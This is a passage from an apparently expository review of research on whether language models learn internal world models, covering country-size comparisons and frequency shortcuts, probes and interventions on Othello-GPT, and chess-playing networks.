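The controlled experiment used models with 163 million parameters, which do not learn the task from ordinary text alone. Chan and colleagues added sentences that named two countries and then stated which had the larger total area. They kept the training data at about 1.1 billion tokens in total and made these sentences 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 per cent of it. Each model trained on its data twice, in about 7,560 steps.

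| Share of task sentences | Mentions matter most | Position | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | near step 200 | dominant to the end | never |
| 0.01% | near step 200 | dominant to the end | never |
| 0.1% | near step 200 | short middle phase | from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | near step 200 | no such phase | within 1,000 steps |

With 1 per cent of task sentences, the drop-one accuracy for area reached 18 points by the end of training, which is large given the rough limit of 29. The model went straight from using mentions to using areas, so a model can learn the method without first answering by position.

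These runs place the critical share somewhere between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent, but they do not show that it is a true threshold. If training time grew in proportion to the task's rarity, a model that took 2,500 steps at 0.1 per cent would take 25,000 at 0.01 per cent, over three times the length of the run. The smaller share would also leave out at least three quarters of the 23,220 pairs of countries, since it comes to only about 5,000 sentences at roughly twenty tokens each.

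*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence for a threshold. Gu and colleagues mixed biographies of 320,000 invented people into web text. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing about these people when the biographies made up 25 per cent of the data or less, and began to improve steadily only above 30 per cent. At a 20 per cent share, its accuracy was still near zero after sixteen times as much training, when it had seen each biography about 3,000 times. They found a similar jump when they trained models to calculate the slope of a line between two points. They explain both results by limited capacity, an explanation similar to the utility rule for planted tasks.

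The two critical shares differ by a factor of several hundred. The conditional claim predicts a difference in this direction, because five attributes for each of 320,000 people make 1.6 million unrelated facts, whereas knowing the order of about 215 countries is enough to answer every question about their relative size. But the comparison is loose, since the two studies used different models and scored them differently.

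### Where the frequency shortcut comes from

The early preference for often-mentioned countries was almost identical in all four conditions, including the one with no task sentences, so ordinary text must be enough to produce it. A model that has learned little else can still reduce its loss by giving common words a higher probability, and this also makes it favour the more common name when it compares two countries. Because large countries tend to be mentioned more often, the more common name is the right answer more often than chance.

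Reversed questions support this explanation. A model asked which of two things is *smaller* will usually be wrong if it names the one mentioned more often. Yet when Chan and colleagues examined the largest OLMo-2 model on nine comparison tasks, the number of mentions was the strongest influence on its answers at the first public checkpoint in eight of the nine reversed versions. The model is very unlikely to have adopted this habit because it produced correct answers to those questions.

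To test the effect of skewed mentions, Chan and colleagues selected ordinary text in which countries appeared about equally often, and separately did the same for the task sentences. They kept the share of task sentences at 0.1 per cent. In the natural mixture, the most common country had 6,800 times as many mentions as the rarest. Making the ordinary text uniform reduced this ratio to 65, and making the task sentences uniform as well reduced it to 11. The frequency phase became much weaker with uniform ordinary text. It almost disappeared when both sources were uniform, and the models also learned to compare areas earliest and most strongly in that condition. The same happened when the question was about economic output. In an earlier abstract, Chan and colleagues made the stronger claim that the frequency phase "disappears" under uniform mentions.

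For people's birth years, the skew in the task sentences mattered more. Chan and colleagues suggest this is because ordinary text mentions people much less often than countries, so the task sentences made up more of what a model read about each person. The most mentioned person appeared 9,598 times in their text, compared with 165,998 times for the most mentioned country.

Mentioning countries equally often weakens the shortcut and gives the model more examples of rare countries, which count as much as common ones in the test. Either change could explain the faster learning. Selecting text by country also changes its subject matter, for instance by leaving out much writing about American politics. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control for this.

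How often a name is mentioned in the training text may affect what a model represents as well as which name it chooses. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports that linear representations of facts, such as the link from France to Paris, are strongly correlated with how often the two names occur together in that text. Chan and colleagues examined only the model's answers, so their experiment cannot show whether mentioning every country equally often improved the representations or merely removed a competing tendency to choose names by how often they are mentioned.

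### The same phases in OLMo-2

OLMo-2 models learned from ordinary text with no added task sentences. Chan and colleagues applied their regression to 26 checkpoints from each of four model sizes. The last column below gives accuracy at the end of the first and longest stage of pretraining.

| Model | When area became the main influence | Final accuracy on country area |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | never | 61% |
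| 7B | never | 65% |
| 13B | about 1 trillion tokens | 74% |
| 32B | about 400 billion tokens | 85% |

All four models moved from relying on mentions to relying on position. This shift made the smallest model worse at the task for a long time. Its accuracy fell from 67 per cent after 5 billion tokens to 44 per cent after 693 billion. A model that always chooses the same position gets exactly half the answers right when every pair appears in both orders, so it does worse than one that follows mentions. Training did not prevent this decline, presumably because such questions are rare in ordinary text and answering them badly adds little to a model's training loss. Chan and colleagues leave open why position takes over, but they suggest that it may depend on the circuits a model uses to copy words from earlier in its text.

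The first public checkpoints come after several billion tokens of training, when much of the frequency phase may already be over. Chan and colleagues therefore retrained the 1B model from scratch for 1,000 steps. By step 200, the number of mentions was already the strongest influence in seven of the nine tasks. In the other two, film takings and the populations of American states, the true values seemed to matter most, but this is probably noise because the effects were small and even the fully trained model was poor at both tasks.

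Even the 32B model did not learn every task reliably. When asked at the end of this stage which of two universities had more students, it chose whichever was named first in both orders for 37 per cent of pairs. On founding years, partway through training, it was right in both orders for 35 per cent of pairs and wrong in both for 30 per cent, which suggests that it knew very little about them. It did much better on country area, where it was right in both orders for 78 per cent of pairs by the end.

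Chan and colleagues attribute the failure of the smaller models to a lack of capacity, but a model can also fail because it answers by a shortcut even though it has the facts. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked fully trained models, including three sizes of OLMo-2, both to compare two things and to state the relevant number for each. Comparing the stated numbers usually gave better answers than asking the models to compare the things directly. For the smallest models, a regression on popularity, word associations and position predicted the choices better than the models' own numbers did. Models with 32 billion parameters relied on their numbers more when those numbers were accurate, while models with 7 or 8 billion showed little sign of this.

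The frequency shortcut also continues to affect answers after its phase ends. A phase in these studies is a period when one strategy has the most influence, though others can still have some. In the small models trained on skewed data, accuracy late in training was still higher when the right answer was the country with more mentions. Lehmann and colleagues found the same preference in finished models of every size. Even when they balanced their questions so that popularity, order, word associations and the model's own numbers varied independently, models were about 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to be right when the more popular item was the correct answer.

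### Memorised pairs or a learned ranking?

The small models trained on sentences with the same wording as the test, about the same countries, so they might have memorised the answer for each pair. To check, Chan and colleagues removed a random 20 per cent of the pairs (4,644) from the task sentences and tested a new model on only those pairs. Late in training, area predicted the model's answers about as well for these pairs as for pairs it had seen.

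This rules out memorised pairs as the main explanation, at least at the 1 per cent share in this run. But it does not show that the model had learned any country's area. Each country appeared in the training set alongside about 170 others, and a model could use those comparisons to rank it. Small transformers can rank items from much less information. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, trained one on a fixed ranking of seven images, using only neighbouring pairs. It then scored above chance on pairs further apart, and in its internal activations the pairs lay along a line, ordered by their distance in the ranking. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, found a similar line with up to twenty items, although the effect faded with further training and the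 published results come from the best checkpoint.

The regression also cannot show whether the model uses areas or only a ranking. In both of these studies, models did better or were more confident when two items were further apart, so answers based on a ranking would also fit a measure based on the ratio of areas. A ranking would still be a modest world model, like the order of a hundred tokens in the planted comparison task. There, an intervention showed that the model used the order, whereas Chan and colleagues have only behavioural evidence. A stronger test would leave some countries out of the task sentences, so that the model had to learn their sizes from ordinary text.

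### When unbalanced data speed up learning

Uniform mentions helped the country models, but Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found an advantage in unbalanced data for factual recall. In *How do language models learn facts?*, they trained models on biographies of invented people, each with six randomly chosen attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. The models first learned how common each attribute value was overall. Their performance then plateaued before they learned which values belonged to which person. The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

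During the plateau, the models were developing the attention patterns that connect a person's name to the attribute in question. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by giving a new model the attention patterns of a trained one, and the plateau disappeared. Seeing a few people often helps a model develop these patterns, which then work for everyone else, so the plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others. Chan and colleagues describe this result backwards, saying that more balanced data shortens the plateau.

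The advantage of uneven data has limits. Zucchet and colleagues made the i-th most common person appear with frequency proportional to i^(−α), so that α = 0 gives everyone equal frequency. The plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8, and a stronger skew was harmful, probably because the models overfitted to the most common people. After the plateau, uniform data worked better, because models trained on skewed data learned the rarest people last. Training on a small group first and then on everyone equally combined the two advantages and left the models with more knowledge at the end.

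Given these conditions, the two studies do not conflict. There are only about 215 countries, compared with tens of thousands of people in some of the biography runs, so any plateau of this kind should already be short. The country data were also far more skewed. In the natural mixture, the most common country had 6,800 times as many mentions as the rarest, whereas with α = 0.7 the ratio for 215 countries would be about 43. Finally, a model can use how often a country is mentioned as a shortcut to its size, but it could not use a person's frequency to predict the attributes in the biographies, because those were random.

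Giving countries invented areas unrelated to how often they are mentioned would help separate these explanations. Some countries would still be mentioned more than others, but guessing from mention frequency would no longer be more accurate than chance. If mentioning all countries equally often still made learning faster, the extra examples of rare countries would be the likelier cause.

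## Othello: tracking a board from a list of moves

An Othello position changes with every move, unlike the order of countries by size. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, which starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. The game ends when neither player can move, after 60 moves at most.

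A written record of an Othello game lists only the squares played, such as "D3, E3". A linear function can work out which squares are occupied, because a square outside the centre is occupied exactly when it appears in the list. The colours of the discs are harder to recover, since later moves may flip a disc many times, and they determine which moves are legal, so they are the real test of whether a network has learned the state.

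Othello is a fairly small world to model. The board has only 64 squares, each with at most three possible contents, and a network can represent the squares separately. The number of squares and their possible contents is therefore a better guide to how easy the game is than the number of ways the discs could be arranged, which is up to 7 × 10²⁹, although play can't reach all of them.

Emphasis is very strong because the training data contain only games. Tracking the board also helps with almost every prediction. Suppose 30 squares are empty, ten of them are legal moves, and the next player picks one of the ten at random. A network that can identify only the empty squares has a loss of 4.9 bits, and one that can identify the legal moves has a loss of 3.3 bits. This 1.6-bit difference is about seven times what a network gained by tracking the counter on its line of four squares.

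### Reading and editing the board

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with eight layers and about 25 million parameters. It started with random weights and no information about which squares were neighbours. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. Another learned from four fifths of the 140,526 championship games they collected.

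They tested both versions on new games and trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest probe error across all layers.

| | Untrained | Expert games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked move is illegal | 93.29% | 5.17% | 0.01% |
| Error of linear probe | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Error of nonlinear probe | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

To check whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues made a new set of 20 million random games that left out one of the four possible opening moves, and with it a quarter of all possible games. A network trained on this set still chose an illegal move only 0.02 per cent of the time. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so the network may have seen some of the test positions, but it had never seen the lists of moves used in the test.

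The nonlinear probe could have computed some of the board itself, but its error of about 25 per cent on the untrained network suggests this was not the main reason it succeeded. Li and colleagues got stronger evidence by editing the network's activations. They chose a square, such as one holding a white disc, and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified the disc as black. They then compared the network's top-ranked moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it left out.

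Without an edit, the network made an average of 2.68 errors in predicting the legal moves on the new board. Editing reduced this to 0.12. The method worked even better on boards that no legal game could produce, reducing the errors from 2.59 to 0.06. A table of remembered games could not have supplied the right moves for those boards. Li and colleagues had to edit several successive layers, because when they changed only one, the next layer could restore the original disc.

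*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that a linear probe can read the board if each disc is labelled "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black or white. Earlier linear probes had failed, so the board had appeared to be stored in a more complicated form. With the new labels, a linear probe classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, compared with about 75 per cent for black and white. Guessing each square's most common content at that point in the game gave 61.8 per cent.

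These labels suit the game because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when we describe the discs as mine and yours. A linear probe for black and white would have to reverse how it reads the same activations after every move, which a weighted sum cannot do. The first probes missed the simple representation because they used black and white as labels.

The new code also made the board easier to edit. Nanda and colleagues could change a disc by adding a single vector to the activations in each layer, and the average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. They also found a linear code for the discs that the latest move had flipped, and this code too affected the network's choice of moves.

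The network seems to use shortcuts as well as the board. From about the middle of the game, it sometimes had the right set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board. This became more common towards the end of the game, where the probes also read the board less accurately. When few squares are empty, most of them are likely to be legal, so a simpler rule may be enough. But editing the network's internal board in the second half of games still changed the moves it predicted, with errors falling from 1.99 to 0.11.

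Later work suggests that a network needs little depth to represent the board this way. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which even a transformer with one layer and one attention head encoded the board linearly, though deeper networks had stronger linear encodings.

### Seven language models on the same game

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the training with seven language models: GPT-2, T5, BART, Flan-T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of random games, all seven chose illegal moves less than 0.1 per cent of the time, so the original result was not specific to one small design.

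They trained each model both from scratch and after pretraining on language. Pretraining on language didn't help the models learn the rules, and when they were trained on 200,000 random games, it made all seven worse. Their error rates were 14 to 21 per cent from scratch and 18 to 45 per cent with language pretraining. The difference disappeared with the full set of games.

The models did less well when Yuan and Søgaard asked for two moves at a time. Trained from scratch on all the random games, they still had error rates of 3 to 6 per cent, compared with 22 to 28 per cent with championship games. A model with a perfect record of the board should have little trouble with a second move, so these models may have had imperfect records, or they may have been poor at using them to predict two moves.

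Yuan and Søgaard compared what the models had learned by looking for a linear transformation that would turn one model's activations into another's. One version of the method used matched examples from the same games, and another had to find the match without them. They report that the models could identify the right positions on the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy without supervision, and that the models' learned board features were highly similar. They conclude that the evidence for a world model is considerably stronger than before.

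The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion, because two models could have similar activations if they share the same shortcuts. Yuan and Søgaard also emphasise that the models learn the layout of the board, but a model could know this fixed arrangement of squares without knowing which disc is on each square after 30 moves. The best evidence that a model tracks the changing board still comes from the probes and interventions on Othello-GPT.

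### Many local rules

Those experiments showed that Othello-GPT represented the board internally and used that representation, but they did not show how it computed the board from the moves. Researchers who examined its neurons in 2024 concluded that it probably relied on a large collection of local rules, each involving a few squares. Vafa and colleagues cite this analysis as evidence that the network depends on heuristics.

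One rule applies to moves on A4. If B4 and C4 are already occupied, a neuron pushes the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", meaning the discs belong to the player who has just moved. A second neuron blocks this if B4 was empty. The rule doesn't check the colours on B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong and later layers have to correct the result. The network needs other neurons for the same arrangement elsewhere on the board.

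The researchers found similar specialisation in how the network chose legal moves. About a thousand patterns can make a move legal, each consisting of an empty square, a line of the opponent's discs and a disc of the player's own. The researchers identified 610 neurons that detected groups of these patterns almost perfectly. Neurons in three of the middle and later layers covered about three quarters of all the patterns.

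Switching off one of these neurons in the middle or later layers usually made the corresponding move less likely, but only by about 1.5 percentage points on average. In the last layer, it instead made the move about 15 points more likely. The last layer may be evening out the probabilities of the legal moves, since every legal move is equally likely in a random game. Other neurons responded mainly to the number of moves played, which is useful because corners and edges are rarely legal early on.

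This was an interim analysis, and the researchers could not rule out that the network also had a single compact method for computing the board. But a transformer's design makes local rules a reasonable solution. A person following a game updates the board after each move, up to 60 times. Nanda and colleagues point out that Othello-GPT would need about 60 layers to do the same, and it has only eight. It therefore has to work out the position from the whole list of moves in a few steps, many of which run in parallel.

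The number of examples helps too. Twenty million games contain about 1.2 billion moves, and each is legal because of at least one pattern. A pattern therefore appears more than a million times on average, though some are much rarer. With so many examples and 25 million parameters, the network has little need for a general rule.

### Two routes to the same board

If the local rules often conflicted or left gaps, the network might treat the same position differently depending on which moves led to it. Vafa and colleagues (2024) applied their sequence tests to the two networks that Li and colleagues trained. They also tested detours, in which they replaced some of the networks' chosen moves with other legal ones and had the networks play on. The last column gives the share of games without an illegal move when they replaced one move in ten at random.

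| Network | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Legal games with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 | not given |
| Expert games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 5% |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% |

The network trained on random games passed every test. It treated move sequences that led to the same board alike and distinguished those that led to different boards. Even when Vafa and colleagues replaced half its moves with the legal moves it ranked lowest, it completed 97 per cent of games legally. If the network relies on local rules, those rules are highly consistent with one another.

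Only the expert-games network failed. Without detours, it completed every game legally, probably because its own choices kept it in familiar positions, but replacing one move in a hundred at random reduced the share of legal games to 66 per cent.

The network's compression score of zero exaggerates the problem, however. For each pair of openings, Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 complete continuations and counted a single disagreement in any of them as failure. With about 50 moves left in a game, the network had to match on about 1,500 moves per pair. If it treated 99.8 per cent of those moves the same way after both openings, and errors were independent, it would pass only about one time in twenty.

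The cutoff of 0.01 also suits random games better. A network trained on random games gives every legal move a similar probability, usually far above the cutoff. A network trained on expert games should give a legal but terrible move almost no chance. The test may then treat that move as illegal, or count a disagreement when its probability is slightly above the cutoff after one opening and slightly below it after another. The detour test avoids this problem because it only checks whether the network's chosen moves are legal, and it still shows a large difference.

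### Learning a new task from the board

The inductive bias probe gave a much less favourable result, even for networks trained on random games. In 2025 Vafa and colleagues trained five new networks, including a transformer larger than Othello-GPT. They then labelled boards 0 or 1 at random and fine-tuned each network on 100 labelled examples, repeating this with 100 sets of labels. For comparison, they trained networks with random starting weights on the same labels.

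| Architecture | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, pretrained | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

Pretraining on Othello didn't make the transformer more likely to give the same answer for two sequences of moves that lead to the same board, and it made the transformer less likely to give different answers for different boards. The other four architectures, which carry a running summary from one move to the next, improved on the first measure but also got worse on the second. If these networks had a good model of the board, they didn't use it for the new task in the way we might expect.

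The test covers only a small part of the game and includes no middle games or endgames. In ordinary games, two lists that lead to the same board almost always contain the same moves in a different order, so a network could pass by checking only which moves had occurred. To prevent this, Vafa and colleagues chose a board that could arise after ten moves and used only the 210 openings that led to it, along with their shorter beginnings.

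The scores also depended heavily on the amount of fine-tuning data. With 10 examples, the pretrained transformer scored 0.862 on R-IB and 0.363 on D-IB. With 500, it scored 0.578 and 0.853. The published results for 10 and 500 examples don't include untrained networks, so the comparison at 100 examples may not hold for other amounts of data.

It is also unclear how well the networks had learned the original game. Vafa and colleagues say in one place that every network's top move was legal about 90 per cent of the time, and in another that it was legal nearly 100 per cent of the time. If the lower figure is right, these networks were much worse at picking legal moves than the one Li and colleagues studied.

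Results on other tasks in the same paper suggested the opposite. The pretrained transformer predicted whether black or white had more discs with 95.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 75.4 per cent for the untrained one. Pretraining also raised accuracy from 85.5 to 96.5 per cent in predicting whether black had more discs in the top or bottom half of the board. The transformer had evidently learned something about the board that helped with new tasks.

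One possible explanation is that random labels don't depend on how similar two boards are. If two positions differ by a single disc, a network that represented the board as separate squares might give them the same label, since most of their features agree. D-IB would penalise it for this, and boards in the first ten moves are often very similar. The questions about counting discs, by contrast, reward generalising between similar boards.

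Vafa and colleagues report that performance on these tasks correlates strongly with the inductive bias scores, combined as R-IB / (1 − D-IB), but they don't give the sign of the correlation. Of the five pretrained networks, the RNN has the highest combined score, about 3.1, yet it answered the question about more discs correctly only 79.2 per cent of the time. The transformer scored about 1.9 and was right 95.6 per cent of the time. This makes it hard to treat a low score on the probe as evidence that a network has no useful model of the board.

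### Enough of the board to choose a move

Vafa and colleagues also took a Mamba model that had learned to predict moves from one million games and fine-tuned it to write out the board. It often put the wrong disc on some squares, but the legal moves on the incorrect board were frequently the same as those on the real one.

The rules explain how this can happen. On my turn, I can legally move to an empty square if the next three squares in a row contain your disc, my disc and a disc of either colour, in that order. If no other legal move depends on that last disc, a network can get its colour wrong and still predict the legal next moves correctly. This agrees with the earlier finding that networks were more likely to confuse boards with the same legal moves than boards with different legal moves.

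A person who updates one board throughout the game needs to remember the fourth disc's colour because it may matter later. A transformer can reread the whole list of moves before each prediction, so it can work out the colour when a legal move depends on it, and an earlier mistake need not carry over. Mamba instead carries a running summary forward, but it also receives no immediate penalty for an error that leaves the next legal moves unchanged.

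A probe can be very accurate even if there are a few errors of this kind. If it reads 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, and its errors are independent, it will get all 64 squares right on only about 77 per cent of boards. Accuracy per square can therefore make a board seem more complete than it is. The errors may be harmless for choosing the next move but matter when someone asks for the exact position.

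### Random games and expert games

The network trained on random moves learned the board better than the one trained on champions' games. The random set had nearly 180 times as many games, and the two sets also differed in coverage and in what training on them rewards. Comparing the original networks cannot separate the effects of these three differences.

Yuan and Søgaard also trained their models on smaller datasets, which helps isolate the effect of the amount of data. The table gives the range of illegal moves across the seven models without language pretraining, each tested on the kind of games it was trained on.

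| Training games | Expert games | Random games |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 21–50% | 36–74% |
| 20,000 | 5–18% | 24–38% |
| about 120,000 (all expert games) | 4–6% | not tested |
| 200,000 | not available | 14–21% |
| 2 million | not available | 8–16% |
| about 20 million (all random games) | not available | under 0.1% |

When trained on 20,000 games, every model made fewer errors with expert games than with random ones. Even with 200,000 random games, five of the seven models made more errors than with 20,000 expert games. Random games are therefore not better at every dataset size, and models needed a very large set of them to reach near-perfect legal play. But expert games are an easier test of legality, because players repeat well-known openings and avoid most of the available moves. A model can often find a legal move by choosing one that experts commonly play.

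The expert-games network most likely failed after detours because its training games covered too few positions. A single bad move can take a game into positions that experts rarely reach, where shortcuts that work in familiar positions may fail. Random play includes far more of these positions and more of the ways each pattern can occur, so a local rule that works only in common openings will produce errors during training and can be corrected.

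The best predictions also differ between random and expert games. When ten moves are legal in a random game, the best prediction gives each a probability of 10 per cent, so missing one of them or including an illegal move increases the network's loss. If experts would choose only two of the ten, a network trained on their games can ignore the other eight with almost no increase in loss. Learning which of the two is better reduces its loss more.

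Choosing a good move may require more knowledge of the board than choosing a legal one. Li and colleagues tested which squares influenced each network by editing them one at a time. In the random-games network, the important squares were almost always those that made the move legal. In the expert-games network, many other squares also mattered, as we would expect if it had learned something about strategy. Together with the probe results, this suggests that the expert-games network had a rough model of the board, though a much less reliable one than the other network's.

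The difference between the networks therefore fits the conditional claim but doesn't show that emphasis is the cause. For a better comparison, researchers could train one network on 120,000 random games and another on 120,000 expert games, then give both the same probes and detours. They could also use a strong computer player to produce 20 million skilled games. If a network trained on those still failed after detours, too little data could not be the explanation. Researchers could then add random opening moves to the skilled games, which would improve coverage while keeping most of the reward for good play.

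### Whether local rules count as a world model

The local rules suggest that superficial statistics and an internal representation of the board are compatible explanations of Othello-GPT, although *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) presents them as alternatives. A network can use many narrow rules to compute a board and then use that board to select its moves.

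Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's 2025 definition of a world model requires a representation of the state, but not any particular way of computing it. Othello-GPT meets their criteria well. A simple function can read the disc colours from its activations, but no equally simple function could read them from the list of moves. Its training never required it to output the board, and changing the board represented in its activations changes the moves it predicts. By this definition, Othello-GPT has a world model even if it computes the board with many local rules.

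*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes the network as having learned a hidden model of the game's rules as well as the board. The evidence for a model of the rules is weaker. A person who understands how to trap a disc can apply the idea in any row, on a larger board or in a new variant. If Othello-GPT has separate rules for separate squares, it may have learned what trapping does in each place without representing the general idea. Its near-perfect play on the usual board doesn't show whether it learned the general idea, because separate rules would lead to the same moves.

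To test whether a network has learned a general rule or only local ones, researchers could leave a pattern out of training in one part of the board and include it everywhere else. Only a network with the general rule should recognise the pattern in the part where it was left out. Changing the rules of the game would provide another test. *MetaOthello* (2026) includes networks trained on 20 million games of one version and others trained on 40 million games from a mixture of versions. Such networks could help show whether a model reuses what the versions have in common or learns a separate set of rules for each.

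## Chess: small specialist models and general language models

Researchers have trained small networks only on records of chess games, while such records make up a tiny part of the text used to train general language models. The rules are the same for both, so the task is about equally easy, but the emphasis on chess in the training data differs enormously. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of emphasis, because general models also differ in size, in their later training as chatbots and in how people ask them for a move.

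Chess is harder than Othello by the measures introduced earlier. Each of the 64 squares can be empty or hold one of twelve kinds of piece, which makes thirteen possibilities, compared with three for an Othello square. Part of the state isn't visible on the board. For example, castling is legal only if the king and the rook have not moved. An otherwise legal move is also illegal if it leaves the player's own king open to capture.

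### Networks trained only on chess games

In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained transformers with about 85 million parameters from scratch on 15,000, 50,000 or 200,000 games. They wrote each move as a starting square and a destination, such as "f1b5" for a bishop going from f1 to b5. This notation let them test the network without a probe, by giving it the moves of a new game followed by the starting square of the next move, and checking whether the destination it predicted was legal.

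The 1,000 test positions came 51 to 100 moves into a game, counting each player's turn as one move, and the move sequences leading to them never occurred in training. The tests left out pawns, which have few moves to choose from. The last three rows of the table count the main kinds of illegal prediction.

| | 15,000 games | 50,000 games | 200,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal destination | 74.0% | 92.9% | 97.7% |
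| The piece never moves that way | 168 | 16 | 1 |
| Another piece is in the way | 48 | 30 | 10 |
| The player's king is left in check | 40 | 25 | 12 |

With more data, the network almost stopped moving pieces in ways their type doesn't allow. Errors involving blocked paths and checks fell more slowly, since avoiding them takes information about several pieces. The amount of data mattered much more than the size of the network. A larger version did worse than the original with 15,000 games (67.8 per cent of moves legal) and hardly better with 200,000 (98.2 per cent).

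When Toshniwal and colleagues instead gave the starting square of some other piece that could legally move, the best network's accuracy fell from 97.7 to 91.9 per cent. Many of these prompts called for moves that no sensible player would make. Such moves are rare in the real games used to train the network, so it followed the rules less reliably on these prompts.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, used far more data, training networks with 25 and 50 million parameters on 16 million games from the website Lichess. The networks read the games one character at a time. The smaller network made legal moves 99.6 per cent of the time and the larger one 99.8 per cent. Against the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish, they scored 46 and 64 per cent, with a draw counting as half a win. Karvonen puts that level at roughly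 1300 on the Elo scale, where grandmasters have about 2500. In a sample of 100 games, each one differed from every game in the training data by the tenth turn, so the networks were not replaying games they had seen.

Linear probes classified 99.1 per cent of squares correctly in the smaller network and 99.6 per cent in the larger one, compared with about 75 per cent in untrained networks. As in Othello, the probes classified pieces as "mine" or "yours".

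Karvonen then tested whether the networks used this board. He picked a piece that the network was about to move and, without changing the list of moves, erased the piece from the activations by subtracting the probe's vector for that piece on that square. Without the edit, only about 41 per cent of the networks' moves were legal on a board that lacked the piece. The illegal moves were usually moves of the missing piece. With the edit, the share of legal moves rose to 90.4 per cent for the smaller network and 92.0 per cent for the larger.

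After the edit, the share of the larger network's moves that were legal on the original board fell from 99.9 to 85.4 per cent. Karvonen found that the network was now moving other pieces onto occupied squares, as we would expect if it treated the erased piece's square as empty. The edit therefore seems to have done more than stop the network from moving that one piece. It was imprecise, though, and in one example it also made the network's record of other pawns less distinct.

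These networks learned from ordinary human games, whereas the Othello network trained on expert games had only a rough model of the board. Karvonen suspected that the expert Othello set was too small, and his set had 120 times as many games. His result supports that explanation but doesn't prove it, because Lichess players vary more in skill than champions do, and their games probably cover more kinds of position. Balogh and Jelasity's results also showed that some chess networks don't use the board that a probe can read from them.

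### Unusual positions and imitation of weak players

Karvonen also had the networks play from positions reached by 20 random moves. Their scores against Stockfish's weakest level fell sharply, as the table shows.

| Network | Normal start | After 20 random moves | Random moves, with skill vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million parameters | 49.6% | 15.7% | 31.3% |
| 50 million parameters | 69.6% | 16.7% | 43.2% |

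Karvonen traced this result to the networks' estimates of the players' skill, rather than to a failure to track the board. The networks make these estimates because good and bad players make different moves. A probe could tell players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with about 90 per cent accuracy. When Karvonen applied it to 4,000 games that began with random moves, it classified 99.4 per cent of them as games between weak players.

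He then took the average difference between the activations in strong and weak players' games and added it to the network. The last column shows the results. The networks recovered about half of what they had lost, so at least part of the decline came from imitating weak players. Full recovery may have been impossible, since random moves often leave one side with a large advantage that no player of this strength could overturn.

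### The 2023 model that could play chess

In September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general language model that continues a text instead of replying in a chat. In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) gave it the moves of a game in PGN, the standard text format for chess games, under a heading that named two of the best players in history. The model made no illegal moves in at least a few thousand. In another early test, 99.7 per cent of about 8,000 moves were legal. Players put its strength at around 1800 Elo. GPT-4, which was already available and generally more capable, could not finish a game against Carlini without making a few illegal moves.

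Later chat models did no better. In November 2024 the blogger dynomight played 13 language models against Stockfish at its lowest difficulty. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) reported that most of the results were as poor as expected and that the 2023 model was the one surprise.

A forum post about the test, *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess*, lists four explanations that the blogger proposed:

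- Large models can play chess after pretraining, but training them to follow instructions destroys the ability.
- The 2023 model was trained on more chess games.
- Some transformer designs suit chess better than others.
- Different types of training data compete with each other, as tasks did for room in the networks trained on planted tasks.

A fifth explanation, from the comments on dynomight's post, is that OpenAI had secretly connected the model to a chess engine. Carlini's results make this unlikely. When he played the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White brings out the king on the second move, the model brought out its king too. It also solved only half as many puzzles when he reached the same positions through an implausible series of moves. An engine chooses its moves by evaluating the position, so we wouldn't expect it to do either.

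The first explanation can't be quite right, because the 2023 model had itself been trained to follow instructions. According to Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, the blogger's follow-up theory was that a completion model naturally continues a list of moves, while presenting the same game as a conversation makes the answers much worse. With three worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o, a chat model, played almost as well as the 2023 model.

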